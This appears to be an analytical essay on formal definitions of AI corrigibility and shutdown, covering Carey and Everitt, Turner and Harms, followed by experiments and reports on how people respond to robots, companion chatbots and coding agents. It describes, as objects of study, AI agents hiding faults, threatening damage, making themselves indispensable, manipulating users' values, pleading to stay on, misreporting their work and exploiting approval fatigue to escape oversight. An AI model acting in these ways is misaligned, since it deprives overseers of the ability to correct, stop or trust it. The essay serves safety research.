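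Without the caution requirement, an agent could stop a vigilant human from pressing by making itself indispensable. For example, the threat to do damage after a press leads even a vigilant human to let a faulty change run. The agent that makes this threat fails the requirement because shutting it down is worth −5.

However, caution only constrains the average value of a shutdown. Suppose that after a press the agent does damage worth −5 if the change was faulty and leaves a benefit worth 5 if it was sound. A shutdown is then worth 0 on average, so the agent counts as cautious, yet the human still lets every change run. The human's expected payoff is 2, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees, but it would be 4 if they could stop faulty changes without punishment.

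### A chatbot that inverts its user's requests

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks to stop, and can open a new chat window when they do. Suppose half of all users value the conversation at 1, the other half value it at −1, and ending it is worth 0 to everyone.

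A "respect-obey" policy, which does not manipulate users and does what they ask, is shutdown instructable. Users who enjoy the conversation stay and the rest leave, so the expected utility is 1/2, as in Carey and Everitt's version.

A "manipulate-invert" policy manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Every user therefore gets the outcome they want, and the expected utility is again 1/2, but the chatbot is not obedient.

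Carey and Everitt say that both policies are shutdown aligned, because the chatbot shuts down whenever the user needs it to, whether or not the user asks. Shutdown alignment is useful where constant supervision is impractical, and together with caution it guarantees a benefit. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A shutdown-aligned policy is also shutdown instructable, in the weaker sense of obeying every press that actually happens, if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and cannot rule out by other means that the human needs it to stop. Such an agent has to get an accurate request from the human and follow it.

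The two policies lead to different outcomes if users change their minds. If a user comes to care only about being obeyed, the inverting chatbot gives them −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if it shut down. The obedient chatbot still does what the user wants, even though nobody has told it about the change.

Oddly, the manipulated users in this version count as vigilant. Vigilance compares a shutdown with what will actually happen, and when a user who wants to leave asks to stay, the chatbot ends the conversation anyway. Manipulate-invert therefore fails the definition only for disobedience, not for manipulation.

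### Influence that the definition permits

According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information. The disclosure example supports a weaker claim, because hiding any fault is shutdown instructable even though the human would get 4 if the agent disclosed. When the agent hides any fault, the human has no evidence either way, and the change is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1 to them. That is better than a shutdown, so a human who never presses is vigilant. The agent would also stop if someone did press, and stopping it would do no harm.

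If the probability of a fault were above 7/12, a concealed change would have a negative expected value. A human who never pressed would then not be vigilant, and hiding would fail the test. So the definition forbids concealment only when the concealed change has a negative expected value for someone who knows that this agent conceals faults. This follows from judging the human's request by the information they have, even though the agent controls much of that information.

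Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition allows other kinds of manipulation. An agent may influence a person's mood, their preferences or their instructions on matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to keep the total positive. It might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

They accept this partly because the definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility informally, partly by what an agent attempts. Intentions are hard to define formally and to observe. A tester can check a behavioural definition without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function. The drawback is that the result applies only to an agent paired with a particular human, so a chatbot that passes with an alert adult might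 fail with a tired child.

### Earlier algorithms and a constrained one

Carey and Everitt use their definition to compare earlier algorithms. Their proofs for the two indifference methods assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, but they also give an example in which it doesn't. In the example, the human prefers shutdown half the time and, if not manipulated, presses the shutdown button in exactly those cases. A manipulated human sometimes fails to press it, and each such failure gives them a utility of −4. Manipulation also earns the agent extra task reward, even with the human's request held fixed. Both kinds of indifferent agent therefore manipulate the human, whose expected utility is then −1/4.

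Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the button press, but here the agent has another motive for an act that influences the press as a side effect. Similarly, a chatbot might flatter its users because flattery makes them talk more. Even if the chatbot is indifferent to whether they leave, its flattery might impair their judgement about leaving.

In the assistance games behind the off-switch game, the agent has a reason to keep the human well informed because it shares the human's goal. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the human's values and everything the human has observed, it controls its own shutdown, and the human never presses the shutdown button unnecessarily. But the agent can do badly if it is wrong about how people react. In their example, a person wants one of three things, and the agent can distort the person's report of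 which one. If the agent manipulates the person and then corrects for the distortion it expects, it scores more than 2/3 when it is right about how manipulation affects the person, and −2/3 when it has the wrong one of two models of that effect. Asking without manipulation and following the answer scores 2/3 under both models.

Their own algorithm maximises any given utility function, with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. If some policy satisfies the constraints, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, so the designer would have to specify that utility to apply them. A designer who could do that could have the agent maximise it directly, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

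Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the constraints. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits before the human decides, an agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. Penalties on large or irreversible effects could help make the agent cautious. They acknowledge that such methods may not satisfy the definition, which requires vigilance with probability one. Obedience also needs a definition of shutdown, and cutting the power may be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network.

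The algorithm also requires the probability that the human will be vigilant under each policy the agent might adopt. Carey and Everitt allow any response rule, but someone has to supply it. If people grow suspicious of agents with bad records, the designer must include the agent's record among the causes of a press. Otherwise the algorithm will check its constraints against a model in which people never learn from that record.

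### Comparing life with the AI on and off

One way to test whether people are in control is to ask what would happen if they wanted something else. Alexander Turner proposed a condition of this kind in 2020, which he called non-obstruction. It needs a set of goals that the human might have and a function, pol, that gives the policy the human would follow for each goal. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal P in the set,

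value of P when the human follows pol(P) and the AI is on ≥ value of P when the human follows pol(P) and the AI is off.

In Turner's example, a human who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses, and it can also choose pancakes, which the human couldn't get alone. An AI that always chooses pancakes helps a human who likes pancakes best and obstructs one who prefers dogs. Because the AI's policy can't depend directly on the human's goal, as the human's own policy does, the AI can be non-obstructive for many goals only if the human's choices still affect what happens.

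Turner thinks this is what people want from corrigibility. An AI could obey every correction and still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to correct it, while one that nobody could correct might be harmless if it gave people resources and left them to decide the rest. The account also covers manipulation. An adviser who steers every shopper to blue shoes, whatever their taste, obstructs those who would have preferred another colour.

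Carey and Everitt prove a theorem based on this idea. They represent a change of mind as a new utility function together with a new response rule, and they compare the agent's policy with shutting the agent down. A policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance does at least as well as shutdown after every such change that leaves the human as vigilant as before. Conversely, if there is even one situation in which the human misses a press they need to make, or in which the agent would ignore a press, the human might have had values that made that situation arbitrarily bad, and the agent would then do worse than shutdown. This is why the definition allows no lapses, however rare. The theorem partly confirms a conjecture by Michael Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

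The theorem does not require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can meet its conditions. For example, a person who comes to depend on an AI might at first score 6 on any of their goals without it and 9 with it. After a year of using it, they might have lost so much skill that they would score only 2 alone.

- Turner's comparison is between 9 and 6, so the AI is non-obstructive for all these goals.
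- The comparison with shutdown is between 9 and 2, so the AI passes by a wider margin than if the person had kept their skills.
- Caution can detect the problem, provided the neutral level is life without the AI. If 6 counts as 0, a shutdown is worth −4.

Turner counts systems that gradually reduce people's autonomy as obstructive. His inequality gives that result if the set of goals includes managing without the AI later on, since this person would then get 2 with the AI on and 6 with it off. The inequality might miss the loss of autonomy if the comparison covers too short a time. Turner suggests a period such as a year, but dependence could take longer to develop.

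The function pol is another weak point, because it is the same whether the AI is on or off. If a person can no longer think of plans they would once have found, the modeller has to record that loss in the state of the world. If the modeller forgets, the person in the comparison is as capable as ever.

A critic raised a related objection in the discussion of Turner's proposal. If pol describes a person who always pursues their goals well, an AI could satisfy the inequality while arranging a disaster for anyone who makes a mistake. If pol instead includes people's mistakes, the baseline may contain outcomes that happen to suit one goal very well, and the AI has to preserve them. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan is perfect for Q but only 40 per cent as good as it could be for P. If the AI knows a plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and much better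 for P, telling them about it would count as obstructing Q.

Turner answered that non-obstruction helps explain what corrigibility is for, rather than being a rule for an AI to follow, and that people are fairly competent at pursuing the goals that matter. He also suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this dealt with the likely cases. With a margin of 2 per cent, the AI could recommend the better plan. This answer is reasonable for a conceptual test, but applying the test to a real agent would still require an estimate of people's competence, and the result could depend heavily on that estimate.

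Another problem with the off baseline is that an AI counts as non-obstructive if it harms people no more than a disastrous AI they would otherwise have built. Turner considers this a silly baseline for conceptual analysis, and it would also be a poor one for a safety test.

### How many AI policies can the human install?

Turner also tried to measure corrigibility by how much the human can change the AI's policy. The model is a game with states and acts. A rule f, which neither player controls, determines how the two players' acts change each player's policy. For example, if the human types a new policy into a terminal, f determines whether the AI adopts it.

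The measure, for a starting time t and a later time n, is

max I(human's policy at t; AI's policy at n),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human can think of. If the human has four such policies and each installs a different policy in the AI, the measure is 2 bits. If the AI disables the terminal, or steers every human policy into installing the same program, the measure is 0.

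Turner is open about the cases in which this number misleads:

- An AI that always installs the opposite of what the human asks for gets the full score, because its later policy still reveals what the human did.
- An AI that kills the human just before adopting the policy they requested can also score highly.
- The score rises if people can make many trivial changes to the AI, even if they can't make an important one.
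- The measure leaves out how much effort a correction takes.
- If the human has too few ways of expressing a correction, an AI can steer them into requesting changes only for situations that will never arise, and still get the maximum.

Because the measure takes a maximum over distributions, it depends on what people could do, however unlikely they are to do it. In the disclosure example, the human can think of pressing whatever happens and of never pressing, and these lead to a stopped agent and a running one. The score is therefore 1 bit whether the agent discloses or hides, even though the human will never press if it hides. Similarly, persuasion does not lower the score in Turner's toy example, because the human presumably has policies that would ignore it, although someone who is free to resist persuasion may still succumb every time. Turner concludes that a smart AI should definitely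 not optimise this measure.

### Measuring the power of the person in charge

Max Harms proposed a measure that depends on whether people act on what they want. It is part of his broader idea of an agent whose only goal is to empower a designated human, the principal, to guide and correct it. Harms treats power as a causal connection, so a person has power over something if their values affect it through their actions.

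Let v be the principal's values, and let v′ be other values chosen at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. Power is then the difference between two averages, both scored by v:

- how good the outcome is when the principal acts on v, while the AI and everything else respond as if the principal's values were v′;
- how good the outcome is when the principal acts on v′ and everything else responds to v′ too.

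Harms's example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other foods 5 per cent of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent of the time. The average value of her meal is 44.5. It would have been 13.3 if she had ordered according to random tastes, so her power is the difference, about 31. With servants who never make mistakes, her power rises to about 57.

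Suppose the servants read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders. She eats pizza every day, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference. An AI that forced her to order pizza would also leave her with no power, because her orders would no longer depend on her tastes. A measure of satisfaction would not detect either problem.

The measure also distinguishes disclosing faults from hiding them. Suppose the human is equally likely to object to faults, valuing them at −4, or to tolerate them, valuing them at 4. If the agent discloses the faults, only a human who objects will press, and the human's power is 1. If it hides them, neither kind of human presses, and the power is 0.

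Harms defines the value of an AI's policy as empowerment multiplied by similarity. Empowerment is the principal's expected power under the policy minus their expected power if the AI did nothing. Similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the values the principal is likely to have under the policy with those they would have if the AI did nothing. Without similarity, the formula would not penalize brainwashing people if that made them more powerful.

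Using inaction as the baseline has strange effects. Suppose the principal would be equally likely to hold either of two views if the AI did nothing, and a conversation changes the odds to 90:10. Under one of Harms's suggested similarity formulas, the AI's score falls by about 31 per cent, whether it brainwashed the principal or taught them some history of philosophy.

A critic pointed out that the AI could not defend the principal against other people's manipulation either, since successful manipulation would be part of the baseline. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would have done so in its absence. The principal would also probably replace an AI that did nothing. If the replacement would have changed the principal's values, the original AI would have a reason to copy that influence.

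Harms suggested a much shorter period of inaction. The proposal supposes that each minute there is a tiny chance the AI freezes until the minute is over, and it uses the values the principal would have during such a freeze, which are more or less the values they have now. The AI could then build the principal a fortress against manipulators on request, even if the principal's values later drifted from what they would otherwise have become. The shorter period avoids most of the odd effects of a long absence, but it weakens the protection, since an AI could presumably shift someone's values a great deal in steps too small to matter in any one minute.

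The AI may also refuse to shut down if it adds up the principal's power at many moments, because shutting down would leave the principal without an AI that obeys them later. When there is only a single decision, the AI obeys a shutdown request because that lets the principal's choice take effect. Harms preferred to give most weight to the present moment, but did not claim to have solved the problem.

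He later withdrew the formula because of a more basic error. The definition of power subtracts the second average, so an AI can raise the score by lowering that average. Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer pizza or broccoli, and values the favourite at 1, the other at 0 and garbage at −1. The AI can see both what the principal likes and what they order.

| What the AI does | Average when acting on v | Average when acting on v′ | Power |
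|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves the order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves garbage if the order matches the principal's tastes, and otherwise serves the order | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The second average contains only orders that match the tastes the AI can see, so serving garbage lowers it to −1. Serving garbage worsens only half the cases in the first average. Real people usually order what they like, so the AI with the higher score would serve them garbage nearly every time. Harms concluded that, on a larger scale, the formula would reward an AI for becoming incorrigible and ruining the world.

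Dropping the second average removes this incentive, but when the principal's wishes were unclear, the AI would then serve whatever most simple values have in common. If most of those values favour gathering power, it might gather power until somebody made the wishes clearer. Harms considered another repair, which kept the minus sign and added a further layer of imagined values, but decided the formula was best kept as a cautionary tale. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target. None of the researchers who read the original seems to have noticed the error, so the episode is mostly a reason not to rely on a formula of this kind before many people have tried to break it.

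### People whose preferences the agent can change

All of these definitions except the policy-modification measure score outcomes by somebody's values. If the agent can change those values, the designer must decide whether to use the original or the changed ones. The disclosure example could have a fourth option, in which the agent reports everything but first persuades the human to tolerate faults. A faulty change that runs is then worth −4 by the human's original values and 4 by their new ones. The human no longer presses the button, so every change runs. If persuasion took little effort, an ordinary maximiser would choose this option, because it would earn 6 rather than the 5 it gets from hiding.

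With persuasion, the human expects 6 by their new values and 2 by their old ones. Full disclosure without persuasion is worth 4. Persuasion is therefore the best option for the human if their new values count, but worse than disclosure alone if their old values do. The human's sincere approval afterwards can't be used to decide which values should count, because the agent produced it.

The definitions give different answers, partly because each holds something different about the human fixed.

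| Definition | What stays fixed about the human | Hiding faults | Persuading the human to tolerate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | How their request depends on its causes | Passes | Passes by the new values, fails by the old |
| Non-obstruction | The policy they follow for each goal | Passes | Passes by either set of values, since no change at all is worth 0 |
| Policy-modification measure | The policies they can think of | 1 bit, as for disclosure | 1 bit |
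| Harms's original measure | The distribution of imagined values | 0, against 1 for disclosure | Close to 0, because similarity collapses |

Only Harms's measure in the table penalises both hiding and persuasion, and it is also the one with the fatal error. Its similarity factor was meant to guard against changes in values, but it would penalise an agent just as much for a good argument that led the human to tolerate harmless faults. A definition that distinguished persuasion from manipulation would need an account of which changes in themselves people would accept, and Harms says he does not know of a good formal one.

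Asking people what they want now does not fully solve this. Harms imagines someone who wishes on Monday that they would want to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to alter their brain. He thinks a corrigible AI should follow the person's instructions and leave their motivation alone, even if their mistrust is unjustified. A commenter thinks the person has conflicting wishes about being influenced, and that the AI should ask when and how they want to be influenced.

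Another commenter suggested that each instruction should carry a limited amount of approved influence. An AI asked to teach someone philosophy could then influence that person's views about as much as ordinary teaching does, without choosing explanations to steer those views or trying to keep them unchanged. Harms thought the idea might work but worried about how an AI would use its approved influence. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that gave its principal certain values, and the AI could use all of its approved influence to instill those values in exchange, while appearing to teach philosophy.

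## How people react to AI agents in practice

Modellers chose the response rules described so far. Experiments, records of product use and a few company decisions show how people behave when they can stop, correct or leave a machine, although most machines in the experiments could do little harm.

Action-independence fails if people stop a machine more readily after one act than after another, and many experiments compare people's reactions to different acts. Policy-independence is harder to test because two agents would have to behave identically in front of people who believed the agents had different goals. People's behaviour can't contradict as-if independence, but it can show how much an agent ignores by reasoning this way.

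### Robots that plead to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, asked people to play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a small desktop robot with a movable face. The robot gave good or poor advice, either politely or insistently. The players knew they would have to switch it off afterwards by turning a dial, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to do so, the robot begged to stay on, whatever its earlier manner, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

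All 38 players with usable results switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Each of the four groups had only 8 or 11 members, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care.

All 38 participants pressed, so their decisions are compatible with action-independence, though a sample that small could easily miss a refusal rate of a few per cent. The timing did depend on the robot's conduct, and an extra 23 seconds would matter to an agent that gains by delay, like the one that tied its operator's shoelaces together. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show what effect begging has.

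*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 85 participants, nearly all students. They spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room. It joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. Afterwards, a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot pleaded with them not to and said it was scared.

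Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Some of the 13 felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

Here the robot's behaviour changed whether students switched it off, contrary to action-independence. An ordinary maximiser facing these students would have a strong reason to plead. Suppose that shutdown is worth 0 to it, and that a run is worth 10 if it keeps quiet but only 1 if it pleads. Keeping quiet then has an expected value of 10 × 1/42, or about 0.24, and pleading has an expected value of 13/43, or about 0.30. The exact ratio depends on the one student who left a silent robot on, but pleading clearly made students more likely to leave the robot on. An agent with as-if independence would ignore this gain and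 plead only if pleading served some other purpose.

The two experiments also gave people different instructions. Bartneck's players were ordered to switch the robot off, and all of them did. Horstmann's participants were only permitted to, and nothing bad would happen if they left the robot running, so leaving it on was not a failure of vigilance. People may resist a robot's plea better when their role requires them to switch it off, but the comparison is only suggestive because the robots, tasks and participants also differed.

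Neither experiment tests policy-independence, because the participants saw the robots do different things. However, iCat begged everyone in the same way, and how long people hesitated depended on its earlier behaviour. A response rule based only on the agent's latest act would miss this effect, so the modeller has to include the agent's earlier behaviour too.

It is less clear which kind of past behavior makes people slower to switch a robot off. People took longer to switch off iCat when it had been polite. When Nao pleaded to stay on, those who still switched it off hesitated for an average of 6.2 seconds if it had been sociable and 14.4 seconds if it had kept to the task. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the task-focused robot's machine-like manner. Times in the task-focused group also varied so much that a few slow people could account for the average.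 Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the plea made no detectable difference to the delay, so a model of how one supervisor responds may not fit another.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

A person who says goodbye to a chatbot is asking to stop, and the chatbot can reply before the person closes the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens next on apps that offer friendship or romance. In three sets of past chatbot conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of the conversations contained a farewell. In the rest, the chatbot may have had no warning that the person was leaving.

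The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps, using a language model to write the user's side of the conversation. Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The five earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising and so gain from longer use, much like the chatbot that Carey and Everitt imagined. The audit doesn't establish whether anyone designed the replies to prolong use.

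De Freitas and colleagues then tested five such replies on 1,161 people. After a 15-minute chat, each participant sent a farewell, received one of the replies or a plain goodbye, and could end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column gives their ratings.

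| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something it still wants to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Protests that it is too early to leave | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

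All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a plain farewell, so action-independence again fails for the timing of the press. It doesn't clearly fail for the decision to leave. In 250 coded conversations where people wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of them repeated that they were going. Many were being polite. The participants had said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave in the first place.

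The effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with the app. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, hinting at something unsaid worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The experiment doesn't test policy-independence, because it varied the reply and the length of the chat, not what people believed about the app's goals.

The last column comes closer to a reaction to the kind of agent, because people who quit an app are judging how it will behave in future. People said they would be more likely to quit after the demand, the pretended restraint or the claim of need. They reported being no more likely to quit after the hint than after a plain farewell, although they rated the hint as more manipulative. If people act as they said they would, a developer who compared whole policies by how long people kept using the app would drop those three tactics and keep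 the hint. In the earlier variant of the disclosure example, suspicion limited how often an agent gained by hiding. Suspicion can't limit the use of the hint in the same way if people recognise the tactic but don't mind it enough to leave.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve each action. These requests produced a record of people deciding, many times a day, whether to let an agent proceed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents, reports that users gradually shift towards letting Claude Code act without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic interprets this shift as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may only be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

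Trust that grows with an agent's good record mirrors the suspicion that grew with a bad one in the disclosure variant. It contradicts any model in which people treat an agent's hundredth request as they treated its first. Policy-independence might still hold if the modeller counts the record among the things people observe. The trend could also arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it and never become experienced users.

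Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. The human's response therefore depends on what the agent presents, contrary to action-independence, although users may often reject a plan to improve it rather than to stop the agent. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the usage data can't show how many approvals were mistakes.

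Many users also choose not to receive permission requests. At some point, 62 per cent have either turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In the off-switch game, only the agent chooses whether to ask. These users make that choice in advance, so an agent that would prefer to wait for a human decision will not get one.

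To measure mistakes, Anthropic ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The noisy human in the off-switch game allows a harmful act less than half the time, however unreliable they are. In this experiment, 86 per cent of the testers allowed the dangerous command, presumably because most of them did not read it.

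Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Part of this drop could be a selection effect, since people who approve without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner. But if the requests themselves tired people, then the human's response rule changes during a session, whereas Wängberg and colleagues assumed it was fixed.

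In the disclosure example, their condition for waiting was that the human stops bad acts at more than twice the rate of good ones. If people wrongly stop 3 per cent of good acts, roughly the share of requests that Claude Code's users reject, the agent should wait for anyone who stops more than 6 per cent of bad ones. A tester early in a session does, but one who has seen 50 requests does not. An agent that wants what the human wants could therefore begin a session by asking and end it by acting alone, partly because its frequent requests had made the human less likely to catch bad acts.

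The agent could avoid this by saving its requests for the acts that matter most, if it understood how those requests affect the human. An agent with as-if independence would have no reason to limit its requests in this way.

The testers were working on code that was not their own, and people might take more care with systems they depend on. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making an automated check the default in place of human approval. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. A response rule that stays the same across requests therefore describes the check better than it describes the testers.

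### How far an agent's words can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well language models persuade people in full conversations, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Nobody in the experiments was deciding whether to stop or correct the AI, so the results are relevant to shutdown only as evidence of how far conversation can shift people's answers and choices.

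In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal and discussed it with an AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

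In another experiment, AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, a conversation with a fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and a conversation with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments contradict action-independence for opinions and donations, and it would be surprising if it held for decisions about a shutdown button. Unlike a survey participant, an overseer knows the system and has a duty to be sceptical of it, but they may also depend on the agent for most of what they know about its work.

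The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters after extra coaching. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate.

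This is a problem for the disclosure example, which assumes that a human who receives a full report presses the button if and only if the change is faulty. A long, rapid report might reassure people regardless of its content. A designer could limit the length and speed of an agent's approval requests, but too strict a limit would exclude evidence the human needs.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The difference in donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This decay is somewhat reassuring if people decide every year whether to keep using a system. It helps little when a supervisor is deciding whether to press the shutdown button, because the agent only needs to delay the supervisor until it has finished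 acting.

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This comes closer to testing policy-independence than the experiments on robots and apps do, because the words stay the same and only people's beliefs about the source change. The result supports the policy-independence assumption, at least for political messages and a label that doesn't suggest bad intentions. People might react differently to a label warning that the AI had deceived its users before.

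### Developers who stop their own models

Developers can stop a whole model as well as a single run, and in 2026 OpenAI did so more than once. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported in August that the company had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks after detecting safety risks in its next model, Astra. In late September, OpenAI canceled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model misreported what it had and had not done more often than the previous version did, and sometimes started tasks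 without asking the user's permission. By then OpenAI had also paused training of its most promising models while it investigated recent incidents, though InfoCity notes that this pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are hard to reconcile with action-independence, since each followed what models had done or what testing had revealed about them. They also look like reactions to a policy, because shelving a model stops it even in cases where it would have behaved well. However, they are single events, and no comparison shows what OpenAI would have done if the same test results had come at a different time or from a less capable model. A developer that relies on tests is also reacting to behavior in tests, so OpenAI would not have canceled the release of a model that behaved well only in them.
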